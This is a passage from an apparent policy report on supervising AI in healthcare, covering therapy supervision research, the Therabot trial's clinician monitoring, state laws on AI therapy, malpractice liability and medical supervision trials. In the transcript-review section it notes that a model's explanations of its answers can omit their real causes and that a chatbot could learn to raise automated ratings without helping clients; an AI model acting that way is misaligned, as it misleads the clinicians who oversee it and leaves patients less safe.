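| Alliance | 0.52 | 1.12* | 0.05 |
| Client's symptoms | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

*Statistically significant

Supervision seems to make therapists more skillful, while the form it takes matters less. The evidence that it improves clients' symptoms is weaker. The uncertainty range for the overall effect runs from no benefit to about half a standard deviation. Schreyer and colleagues rate the certainty of all these results as very low, and only three of the 32 studies had a low risk of bias.

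One trial in the review, by Andersson and colleagues, tested more directly whether discussing a patient in supervision helps that patient. The researchers randomly chose which patients each therapist would discuss, and those patients did no better than the others. Therapists may have applied what they learned to all their patients, which would hide a benefit. If so, that would mean supervision works mainly by teaching the therapist rather than by catching errors in particular cases.

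In a trial by Monson and colleagues, therapists and their consultants listened to recordings of sessions together. The symptoms of these therapists' clients improved about as much as when therapists had no consultation. Monson and colleagues suggest that listening left too little time to discuss the cases. Recordings may be more reliable than memory, but there is time to play only a few minutes of them in a one-hour meeting.

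Better technique doesn't always help patients either. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a German trial by Weck and colleagues in which independent raters scored trainees' skill at treating depression. The trainees who received their scores and suggestions for improvement became more competent, but their patients' depression improved no more than that of the other trainees' patients.

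*Beyond the “Acid Test”* argues that researchers have put too much weight on client outcomes when they evaluate supervision. The objection has some merit, because the therapist, the method and the rest of the client's life all come between the supervisor's advice and the client's recovery, and any of them can hide a real effect. The obvious alternative for a regulator is to count how many of the trainee's mistakes supervisors find and correct, but none of these studies did so, which leaves psychotherapy without an error capture rate that could serve as a benchmark for AI.

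### An AI therapist with a complete transcript

Supervision of a therapy chatbot can avoid the most obvious weakness of therapists' supervision, which is reliance on the therapist's own account of the session. If the service saves its conversations, the supervisor can read exactly what the client wrote and how the chatbot replied, including the remark about the family and the chatbot's change of subject.

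The transcript shows the supervisor what the chatbot wrote but not why. She would ask a trainee to explain, but researchers have repeatedly found that a language model's explanation of its answer can omit what led to the answer. She should therefore treat the chatbot's account of its own conduct as a guess, however sensible it sounds. She can also run the same conversation many times with the client's remark worded differently, which she couldn't do with a trainee, and see which wordings lead the chatbot to ask about suicide.

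A trainee can use a supervisor's advice with the next client, but a chatbot will generally repeat its mistake until the company changes the model or its instructions. The supervisor therefore needs a way to reach the people who can make that change.

A large service would also produce far too many transcripts for its supervisors to read. A human trainee helps, imperfectly, by bringing up the sessions that worried her. With a chatbot, software has to choose which transcripts the supervisors read. It might search for phrases linked to suicide, or use a second language model to score each conversation. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* describes scales that let a language model rate automatic transcripts of therapy sessions. Weck's trial is a reason for caution, because a chatbot could learn to get higher ratings without helping anyone more.

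Clients can provide a separate check. In routine outcome monitoring, they regularly fill in short questionnaires about how they are doing, so a supervisor can see who is getting worse even if the therapist hasn't noticed. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* cites a study by Reese and colleagues in which therapists who discussed these results with their supervisors had better outcomes than those who didn't. A chatbot service could collect these answers from every client at almost no cost. It would learn less about clients who stop using the service, some of whom may be doing badly.

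### How clinicians watched Therabot

Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built, shows how much human attention an AI therapist can need. Its first clinical trial, published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025, enrolled people who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot as much as they liked for four weeks, while a comparison group of 104 people had no access, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

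Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group than in the comparison group, and participants rated their relationship with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients typically rate theirs with a therapist. The comparison group was on a waitlist, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) notes, so the trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting but doesn't show whether it was as good as a human therapist.

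In a trial of the chatbot Therabot, researchers and trained clinicians examined all of its responses and contacted participants directly when one was inappropriate. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate responses, such as medical advice.

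Roughly 100 users sent an average of 260 messages each, so 13 corrections is about one for every 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. A company would naturally prefer to publish the rate per message because it sounds better, but a client deciding whether to use the service should care more about the rate per user.

The 15 safety interventions weren't necessarily prompted by the chatbot's errors, since many people with depression have suicidal thoughts, whoever is treating them. When staff intervened, they had to contact the person in time, which an auditor of finished transcripts can't do. As with the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, the results can't show how safe the AI would have been alone.

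Reading everything was feasible because the trial was small. If Therabot sent one reply per message and a clinician spent five seconds on each message or reply, reading one participant's four weeks of conversation would take her about 43 minutes. That is about 12% of the six hours the average participant spent with Therabot. The California associate's two hours of supervision for 25 hours of counseling are 8%, so complete review of a text chatbot would take only about 1.5 times as much time per hour of therapy as the supervision California already requires.

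This kind of review is difficult with many clients. With 10,000 similar users, clinicians would need about 7,200 hours every four weeks to review conversations, or 45 people working full time without breaks. At the trial's rates, the service would also need about 1,500 safety interventions and 1,300 corrections over a comparable period of use. Software could reduce the reading by choosing which conversations clinicians look at, but someone would still have to call the same number of people in danger.

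### Banning AI therapy or supervising it

On August 1, 2025, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for qualified professionals and excludes chatbots. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* lists "unregulated artificial intelligence systems" among the providers from which it is meant to protect the public.

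The Illinois law bars anyone from using AI to make therapeutic decisions, but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and "supplementary support" tasks, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) from IDFPR, the state's professional regulator. The law firm Orrick explains in *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) that these tasks expressly exclude therapeutic communication with clients. A service run like the Therabot trial would therefore apparently be illegal, even if clinicians read every reply.

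The act exempts peer support and religious counseling, as *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025) points out. The act may also do little about general-purpose chatbots, which many people confide in but companies don't offer as therapy.

Nevada passed a similar restriction in 2025. Utah took a more permissive approach the same year and lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they aren't human.

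Utah also lets an AI do more in psychiatric treatment than Illinois does, though the AI does not provide therapy. In the Legion pilot, the AI renews prescriptions and physicians check the renewals in stages. It may not diagnose, start a drug or change a dose, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Patients must be stable and not have been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year, according to Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce presents the pilot as a response to the state's shortage of mental health care.

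Utah's method suits prescription renewals better than it would suit therapy. A renewal ends in one decision, which a physician can approve or stop before the patient gets the drug. A course of therapy with a chatbot involves hundreds of replies, and the client reads each one immediately. If a clinician had to approve every reply first, the client might wait hours for an answer mid-conversation. Supervised AI therapy would therefore have to rely mostly on later review, with a person on call for emergencies.

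The strongest argument for allowing supervised AI therapy is that many clients have no alternative. Almost three-quarters of the people in the Therabot group were receiving no other treatment. Illinois's ban may take the supervised service away from people in their position. They can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot, but probably no clinician would notice if they were in danger.

The case for the ban is that promising supervision costs a company much less than providing it. The Dartmouth team had a small trial and strong reasons to read the conversations carefully. A commercial service with a million users would be under pressure to read less, and its clients couldn't tell. Illinois can enforce much of its law by checking what companies advertise. A state that allowed supervised AI therapy would have to find out whether anyone was reading the conversations and calling clients when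 necessary.

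## Who pays when supervision fails: liability of supervisors, employers and developers

A state can encourage people to review an AI's work by sending inspectors or by making someone pay when a mistake in unreviewed work harms a patient. American medicine relies heavily on liability. In theory, a supervisor who must compensate patients for errors she should have caught will look for them even without a regulator watching. But she may seldom have to pay, and checking carefully may cost her more than it saves her.

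### How a supervisor becomes liable

Suppose the clot in the Arizona patient's calf travels to his lungs and causes lasting damage. Although the physician never met him, a court could hold her liable on several grounds.

| Route | What the patient or the board must prove | Is careful supervision a defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The supervisee was negligent while working for the employer or principal | No |
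| Negligent supervision | The supervisor did not take reasonable care, and proper supervision would have prevented the injury | Yes |
| Negligent delegation | The supervisor gave the task to someone she should have known was unqualified or not permitted to do it, and injury followed | Usually not |
| Discipline by a licensing board | The supervisor broke a professional rule, whether or not anyone was hurt | It depends on the rule |

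Under vicarious liability, one party is legally responsible for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the first party was not at fault. That relationship is usually employment, in which case lawyers call the doctrine *respondeat superior*. *What Is the Medical and Legal Risk of Physicians Supervising Advanced Practice* (2024) urges physicians to weigh this liability carefully when they supervise other clinicians. The Arizona physician employs the assistant, so she owes damages for the assistant's negligence even if she read the record very carefully that evening.

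If a hospital employs the assistant, the hospital is the obvious defendant, and the physician's liability depends largely on how much control she had over the work. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an obstetrician asked a hospital's intern to look after a newborn, whom the intern injured with silver nitrate eye drops. Pennsylvania's supreme court let a jury decide whether the intern was temporarily working for the obstetrician, and compared the obstetrician to the captain of a ship. Many courts have since dropped the comparison because a surgeon no longer controls everyone in the operating room.

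Negligent supervision is the supervisor's own failure. In *Andrews v. United States* (1984), a physician assistant at a military clinic drew a woman he was counseling for depression into a sexual relationship. A federal appeals court held the government liable because the supervising physician had heard about the relationship and done too little to investigate. The government was not liable as the assistant's employer for his conduct, since he had acted for his own ends, outside his job.

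In *Simmons v. United States* (1986), another appeals court held the government liable as the employer of a social worker who had a sexual relationship with his therapy client. The court reasoned that he had mishandled the client's emotional attachment to him, and that handling this attachment was part of his job.

A patient who alleges negligent supervision must also prove that proper supervision would probably have prevented the injury. The man with the clot would have to show that a careful physician would have opened the record, doubted the diagnosis and reached him in time, which are the factors *v*, *d* and *a* of the error capture rate. In most civil cases "probably" means more than 50%. If careful reviewers notice only 40% of errors like this one, a physician who never looked can argue that looking would probably not have prevented the injury. Supervisors who neglect their duty are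 therefore harder to hold liable where even careful supervision catches few errors.

### Supervisors who never saw the patient

Courts disagree about whether supervisors owe a duty of care to patients they have never met. In *Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hospital* (1992), an obstetrician on call for residents waited at home for them to phone. They called when a baby's shoulders became stuck during delivery, and he arrived too late to help. North Carolina's supreme court held that he owed the patient a duty of reasonable care in supervising the residents, and left a jury to decide whether waiting for a call met that duty.

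In *Lownsbury v. VanBuren* (2002), Ohio's supreme court held that a doctor who agrees to supervise residents at a teaching hospital can have a physician-patient relationship with a patient he has never seen or discussed. Virginia's supreme court had declined to find such a relationship in *Prosise v. Foster* (2001), where residents treated a child without consulting the attending physician on call.

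A supervisor's liability depends largely on what she agreed to do. If a physician promises in writing to review every tenth chart, a patient's lawyer can check whether she did. A failure to supervise is harder to prove under a vague agreement, which may help explain why so many of the agreements Lesaca describes don't specify what the physician should check.

### Delegating to the wrong person, and losing a license

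In *Central Anesthesia Associates v. Worthy* (1985), a student nurse anesthetist supervised by a physician assistant gave the anesthetic, and the patient was seriously harmed. Georgia law required a physician trained in anesthesia to direct the work. The state's supreme court treated the breach as negligence in itself, so the patient didn't need experts to prove that the arrangement was careless. A physician who switched on an AI function for patients its license didn't cover could face a similar claim.

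Licensing boards can act before anyone is injured. In *Magit v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1961), an anesthesiologist had let foreign-trained doctors without California licenses give anesthesia under supervision. California's supreme court agreed that this was unprofessional conduct, however close the supervision, but told the board to reconsider revoking his license. Under a rule like this, a physician who let an unlicensed AI practice under her name could face discipline, which is probably why Doctronic wanted Utah's waiver to cover the named prescriber.

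Board discipline can also give supervision more substance than a lawsuit does. At its meeting of May 21, 2026, the Utah Medical Board discussed Doctronic and then turned to practitioners on probation. One brought her proposed supervisor, who described their meeting schedule, his review of her charts and the reports he files. The board approved him and also backed suspending the license of a doctor who had missing reports and had failed an audit of his continuing education, but it had no comparable power over the AI.

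### How often supervisors pay

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how often supervisors pay for a supervisee's mistake. The federal malpractice data bank lists each payment under the practitioner for whom the insurer made it, and a settlement in the name of a hospital or practice may not appear under any individual. *Physician Assistant and Nurse Practitioner Malpractice Trends* (Brock, Nicholson and Hooker, 2017) used these records for 2005 to 2014 and found 11 to 19 payments a year per 1,000 physicians, but only about 1 to 2 per 1,000 physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Assistants may have lower rates because they take on less risky work or because patients sue the physician and her insurer pays, but the records don't show which.

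*Medical Errors Involving Trainees* (Singh and colleagues, 2007) examined 240 malpractice claims from insurers' files in which a trainee's error had injured a patient. Lack of supervision contributed to just over half of them. Because the study included only cases that had led to a claim, it doesn't show how likely a supervisor is to face one.

Most injured patients never make a claim. Localio and colleagues (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, traced patients from 1984 New York hospital records and found that fewer than 2% of those injured by negligence had filed one.

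### What a careful check is worth to the supervisor

From a purely financial point of view, a supervisor gains from reviewing a case if

**e × d × k × s × L > the cost of the review**

As before, e is the supervisee's error rate and d is the chance that the reviewer notices an error. The chance that a missed error leads to a paid claim is k, the supervisor's share of the payment is s, and the damages are L. For simplicity, the formula assumes that the reviewer corrects every error she notices.

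Suppose e = 1%, d = 50%, k = 2%, s = 1 and L = $400,000. Reviewing a case then saves her $40 on average. If the review takes five minutes and that time costs $10, she should review every case. If the error rate is 0.1% instead, a review saves only $4, so she loses $6 by doing it. She breaks even at an error rate of 0.25%. These numbers are illustrative, but with any others, a more accurate AI still gives its supervisor less reason to check it.

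A glance can save more than it costs even when a proper review doesn't. At the same hourly rate, a ten-second look costs about 33 cents. If it catches 5% of errors, it saves 40 cents on average at an error rate of 0.1%. Liability would then give the reviewer a financial reason to open the record and sign almost immediately, which is close to what ProPublica says Cigna's doctors did.

Her savings are also much smaller than the benefit to patients. Suppose one missed error in ten causes $400,000 of harm. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a five-minute review prevents $20 of harm on average and costs $10, so it is worth doing. But the supervisor saves only $4, because most injured patients never receive compensation from her.

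The 2% is probably too high as well. Many missed errors do no harm, and the patients in Localio's study rarely filed a claim even when negligence had injured them. Most physicians also carry insurance. If the insurer bears 95% of the cost and her premium doesn't change, the $40 in the first example falls to $2, and the review no longer pays for itself.

The formula leaves out conscience, professional pride and the distress of a lawsuit, which may matter more to a physician than the money. But *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies and reported that most found no link between a greater risk of liability and better care. The studies covered doctors in general. Supervisors might respond differently, but there is little reason to expect them to respond more, since they are a step further from the patient.

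### When the supervisee is software

A resident has a career to lose, so her supervisor can count on her to be careful for her own sake. An AI system has no assets for a patient to claim and no reputation that it works to protect. A regulator could withdraw the system's license, as Bressman and colleagues propose, but the company would bear the loss.

Vicarious liability is also hard to apply to software. An employer pays for a resident's mistake because the resident was negligent, and the law has no established way to find a program negligent. If an AI makes the same mistake, the patient normally has to show that a person or company was negligent, or that the product was defective. Either can be hard to prove when no one can explain how the system reached its answer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes how this opacity makes it harder to establish what caused an error,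 and therefore whether the physician or the developer is at fault.

The easiest person to blame is often the one whose name is on the record. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, protecting the system and its makers, even when the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practiced after ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

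A physician who must clear a queue of AI drafts is in a similar position. She signs the result but can't change the model, the questions it asks or the number of cases she receives. The description fits less well if she freely chose to lend her name to the service for a fee. An injured patient also needs compensation, and a physician with insurance is often the easiest person to get it from. A better objection to making her pay is that it does little to prevent the next error if only the company can fix its cause.

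Clinicians largely expect to take the blame. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. A psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* assumed they would be liable as "the clinician of record", but could not say who would be liable if the AI's advice was wrong. The psychiatrist said this uncertainty made every AI-assisted decision "feel like standing on sand".

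### Who answers for a renewal in Utah

When a physician wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about one clinician with a license and an insurer. Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, contrast this with Doctronic's service, where responsibility is spread across five parties. According to Nonalgorithmic, these are the company that built the AI, a physician on contract who checked some earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient, who had to agree to the terms of service. Jaiswal and colleagues report that those terms capped damages, required individual arbitration and denied that the service created a physician-patient relationship.

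The company appears to have changed the terms since then. Slides from the State of Utah list updates "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. Under Doctronic's current *Terms of Service*, a patient does have a relationship with the physician of record, and each renewal counts as that physician's practice of medicine, "whether or not that physician reviews an individual renewal". The table combines these terms with the state's agreement.

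| Party | Its position if a renewal causes harm |
|---|---|
| Doctronic | Patients keep their legal remedies against it, but its liability stops at the limits of the relevant insurance |
| Named physician | The renewal counts as her practice of medicine, but the state's licensing division won't discipline her merely for being named on it |
| State agencies | Doctronic must cover claims against them that arise from the pilot |
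| Pharmacy | Its pharmacist may refer any renewal to a physician |
| Patient | She may have to cover the company's losses if she knowingly gave false or materially incomplete information |

The new terms are better for patients, because a physician can hardly argue, as the one in Virginia did, that she had no relationship with the patient. But she accepts responsibility for renewals she may never see, and the state has removed one of her reasons to look at them. An apparently earlier version of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* described renewals as issued under the physician's "supervision". The current version calls her the "named prescriber", which describes the role more accurately.

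A patient would still have trouble making a claim. The terms require most disputes to go to private arbitration, one patient at a time. She can opt out by writing to the company within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms, but since a renewal can last 90 days, the harm may appear only after that deadline. If a faulty update injured many patients at once, the insurance limit could also be too low, because they might all be claiming against the same policy.

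Patients may also find it hard to get evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy exempted the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. But Doctronic promised in its proposal to log every decision, and the agreement leaves federal privacy law in force, so a patient may still be able to get a copy. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen warned that patients may struggle to find out who is responsible while AI vendors keep broad contractual protections.

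Such obstacles reduce *k* and therefore the incentive to check. In the example with a 1% error rate, cutting *k* from 2% to 0.5% lowers the value of a review from $40 to $10, which equals the cost of the review.

Utah could have made up for some of this in the agreement. According to the National Law Review, the state's AI law allows such agreements to include restitution to users and civil fines. Doctronic's agreement includes neither. If the company breaks its obligations, the state can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and cancel the agreement if the plan isn't good enough.

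### Jurors and the doctor who disagrees with the AI

Liability could also affect what a supervisor decides once she has read the case. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers varied whether an AI had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

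| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Agreeing with the AI offered some protection from liability, while disagreeing with it when it was right made a loss much more likely.

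The same pattern could encourage a supervisor to defer to the AI. Suppose she and the AI prefer different treatments, either mistake would do equal harm, and the odds in court are like those in the experiment. She would lose in court half the time if she wrongly followed the AI, and three-quarters of the time if she wrongly overruled it. To minimize her legal risk, she should overrule the AI only if she is at least 60% sure that she is right. Her patients would do better if she overruled it whenever she was more than 50% sure. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment tested missed findings, not treatments, but it suggests that fear of a lawsuit could add to automation bias.

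Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested a treatment decision in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. In their scenario, an AI recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and she is harmed. American adults rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

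| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

American participants rated the doctor about 0.7 points lower for rejecting standard advice from the AI than for accepting it. When the AI recommended something unusual, the ratings were about the same whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. In Germany, 248 physicians also judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice, which matters because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. But even the lowest American rating was above the middle of the scale, so most participants probably didn't think that rejecting the AI's advice was reckless.

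Supervisors may be less likely to be found liable if they can show that they worked carefully. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 participants that varied how the radiologist had worked. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice, although the conclusion was equally wrong in both cases. The study didn't explore why, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Perhaps participants saw the second review as a sign of care. If real juries react the same way, hospitals have a financial reason to require two reviews, even if the second is too hasty to catch any errors.

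All of these participants read short summaries. Real jurors hear from witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach them.

### Moving liability to the developer

Under the licensing plan from Bressman and colleagues, liability would depend on how much the AI does alone. According to Penn LDI, the supervising clinician and her institution would be liable for an AI with a restricted license or for its higher-risk functions. As the AI gains autonomy, for instance in lower-risk work, liability would pass to the developer. This seems fair because whoever makes the decision would be liable for it.

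A company can make a physician the supervisor in name only. If her signature transfers liability to her, the company has reason to pay for it whether or not she reads anything. American product law already has a similar rule, the "learned intermediary" rule, under which a manufacturer of drugs or medical devices can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. To prevent abuse, liability would have to depend on what the supervisor could have done. A service that allows her ten seconds per case should count as autonomous, even if she approves every decision.

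Strict liability would avoid much of this argument, because a developer would pay for injuries its system caused whether or not anyone had been careless. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 moves partway toward this. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. The patient still has to show that the product was defective, but a court may presume a defect or its link to the injury when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

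The best argument for making developers pay is that they can correct an error everywhere at once. With the earlier figures and an error rate of 0.1%, claims cost an average of $8 per case. A developer that halves the error rate saves $4 per case, or $4 million over a million cases. Five-minute reviews of the same million cases would cost $10 million, catch half of the errors at best, and have to be repeated for the next million.

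But $8 is twice what Doctronic charges for a renewal. A company facing such costs would have to make its system safer, raise its price or withdraw. Patients with no doctor might be worse off if it withdrew. An error rate of 0.01% would cut the cost to 80 cents, so strict liability would mostly threaten services that make many harmful errors, or whose errors lead to unusually high damages. Strict liability would also leave the developer paying for mistakes that a clinic caused, for example by feeding the AI out-of-date records, unless the law let the developer recover the money from the clinic.

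Some developers already accept liability. IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist, received FDA authorization in 2018, and its developer carries malpractice insurance for the system's decisions. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance for its AI, and *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, published on JD Supra, suggests that this coverage may influence how later regulators and courts assign responsibility. The AMA has long held that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures and insure against them.

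Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient is paid, but it can weaken the incentive to be careful unless premiums depend on the insured company's conduct. An insurer could charge less to a service whose reviewers catch most of the errors planted to test them, or refuse to cover one that allows too little time per case. It would also see claims from many clinics, so it could notice patterns that no single supervisor would. Insurers currently have few AI claims on which to base premiums. If patients seldom manage to bring claims, insurers will also have little financial reason to ask whether anyone is checking the AI's work.

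## Whether supervision catches errors: the evidence from medicine

An insurer would need to know both whether anyone checks an AI's work and how much the checking achieves. Medicine has long relied on supervision, but the evidence on how well it works is surprisingly limited. Researchers can't ethically leave new doctors alone with patients to see what happens, so they have mostly tested whether extra supervision helps. Other studies have counted the mistakes that a particular check catches, or compared clinicians who work under different laws.

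### Trials of closer supervision

The best-known trial, by Finn and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018. At a large academic hospital, 22 attending physicians each worked under two arrangements in random order. In one, the attending joined the residents' work rounds on patients already admitted. In the other, the attending was available but did not join those rounds. The researchers counted medical errors among 1,259 patients.

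| | Attending available | Attending on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 | 91.1 |
| Time interns spent speaking on rounds | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |
| Attendings who rated the quality of care favorably | 80% | 100% |

The error rate was 15% lower with the attending on rounds, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician who summarized the trial for colleagues, goes too far in concluding that the attending's presence doesn't improve safety. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect anywhere between about 35% fewer errors and 10% more, and many hospitals would gladly accept a 15% reduction. Ciarkowski also points out that the trial took place at a single center whose program emphasizes residents' autonomy, so its residents may have needed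 the attending less than others would.

The attendings were more confident about the care when they had been on the rounds. Their confidence is weak evidence that they caught more mistakes, since the error count didn't clearly show that they did.

Intensive care seems a likelier place for supervision to matter, because patients can deteriorate within minutes and senior doctors traditionally go home at night. *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) compared two night schedules at a 24-bed unit in Philadelphia, assigning whole weeks at random to one or the other. In some weeks, an intensive care specialist (intensivist) stayed in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. and took charge of all the patients. In the other weeks, residents ran the unit at night and could phone the daytime intensivists.

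Among 1,598 patients, having an intensivist present on the first night made no significant difference to how soon they left the unit. It also had no clear effect on deaths. The estimated risk of dying in the unit was 7% higher with an intensivist present, but the plausible range was from 10% lower to 28% higher.

*An Official American Thoracic Society Systematic Review* combined this trial with three observational studies and found almost identical odds of death with and without a night intensivist (odds ratio 0.99, range 0.75 to 1.29).

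One possible explanation is that these units already had good supervision. Relias Media's *Nighttime Intensivist Coverage May Not Benefit All ICUs* describes an observational study of 49 units. Night intensivists were associated with 38% lower odds of death in units where daytime doctors could choose whether to consult an intensivist, but with no benefit where an intensivist had to be involved during the day. Supervision could plausibly help most where there is least of it, but the Thoracic Society's review also divided units by their daytime staffing and still found no association between night intensivists and mortality.

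A Brazilian trial called TELESCOPE tested the idea in intensive care units that didn't routinely have daily rounds led by a qualified intensivist. It involved 30 units in public hospitals, according to ISGlobal, the research institute where one of the investigators works. Half added daily video rounds with an experienced intensivist elsewhere, who also held monthly meetings to review the unit's results. HealthDay's *Tele-ICU Rounds Ineffective in Shortening ICU Stay for Patients* (2024) reports that patients in these units did not leave intensive care any sooner. A remote specialist can recommend a change, but the bedside team needs the staff and equipment to make it.

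None of these trials compared supervision with no supervision. In Philadelphia, for example, residents had to discuss every new admission and critical event with a more senior doctor within an hour, by phone if necessary. If trainees make 100 errors, and ordinary supervision catches 60 of them while closer supervision catches 66, the number that reach patients falls from 40 to 34. That is also a 15% reduction, and a trial the size of Finn's would probably miss it. Ordinary supervision catches most of the errors in this example, but a trial that only tested extra supervision could not show that.

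Deaths and length of stay are also blunt measures. About 18% of the patients in the Philadelphia trial died in the unit, most of them presumably because they were extremely ill. If a night intensivist prevented one death in 50 by catching a resident's mistake, the death rate would fall from 18% to 17.6%, a difference the trial was far too small to detect.

### What radiologists correct the next morning

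Radiology offers a more direct measure. In many teaching hospitals, a resident reads the overnight scans, and doctors treat patients based on her report. A senior radiologist reads the same scans in the morning, which leaves a record of each disagreement.

Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, examined reports on 993 CT and MRI scans from three weeks of nights at a British trauma center. Consultants (senior radiologists) changed 144 of the residents' reports (14.5%). Most changes were minor, but 56 (5.6%), or nearly three a night, could have affected the patient's treatment, and 18 of those involved a critical finding. The resident had left out a finding in four-fifths of the 56 cases and had reported but misjudged one in the rest.

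Two years later, the researchers looked up the patients whose reports the consultants had changed and found no documented harm. They suggest that the morning review may have corrected the errors in time, which is encouraging for a check after the fact. But they didn't follow up the 849 reports that the consultants had left unchanged, so they would have counted a report as correct even if the resident and the consultant had both missed a small tumor.

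Other hospitals have recorded similar rates of serious disagreement. *Radiology resident preliminary reporting in an independent call environment* (Weinberg, Richter and colleagues, 2015) covers 135,902 scores that senior radiologists gave residents' reports over about four years. The seniors recorded a major discrepancy in 1.7%, close to the 1.8% in Dean's most serious category. The rate was 0.6% for ultrasound and 3.7% for MRI, so a hospital could expect second readings to find about six times as many major discrepancies in MRI scans as in the same number of ultrasounds.

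Not all of these disagreements are trainees' errors. A pooled analysis of 58 studies, covering more than 388,000 CT scans, found major discrepancies in 2.2% of scans first read by residents and 2.9% of those first read by fully qualified radiologists. The difference could be due to chance, and the qualified radiologists may have had harder scans. But second readers evidently find major discrepancies in experts' work too, and a rule that requires review only of juniors would miss them.

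The most important result in this literature for designing a check comes from the same analysis, which found that second radiologists reported fewer major discrepancies when they could see the first radiologist's report. The rate averaged 2.0% in the 43 studies where they could see it and 12.1% in the five where they couldn't. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a radiologist who has seen the first report raises only about one in six of the major disagreements she would have raised without seeing it.

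The true ratio may be much smaller. The average from the five studies could plausibly lie anywhere between 4.4% and 29.4%, because there are so few of them. Those studies may also have involved more difficult scans. Two people who work separately will also differ on judgment calls where neither is wrong, so some of the extra disagreements would be false alarms. Even so, the direction of the difference fits the experiments on anchoring, and people usually review an AI's work with its draft already on the screen, which resembles the setup in the 43 studies.

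The timing of supervision also matters. Some hospitals now have senior radiologists issue final reports overnight. An evaluation of one such change found that the emergency department had to call back fewer patients the next day, although it had recalled few before.

### Pharmacists and filled doses

The clearest measure in medicine of the share of errors a supervisor catches comes from a hospital pharmacy, where technicians filled doses and a pharmacist verified them before they went to the wards. Over seven months, researchers observed this process for 140,755 doses and recorded errors themselves, so they knew about mistakes the pharmacist missed.

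The technicians made an error in 3.6% of doses, and the pharmacist caught 79% of those errors, so about 8 of every 1,000 doses left the pharmacy with an error. A physician panel judged that nearly a quarter of these undetected errors could have harmed a patient, which is about 250 doses over the whole study.

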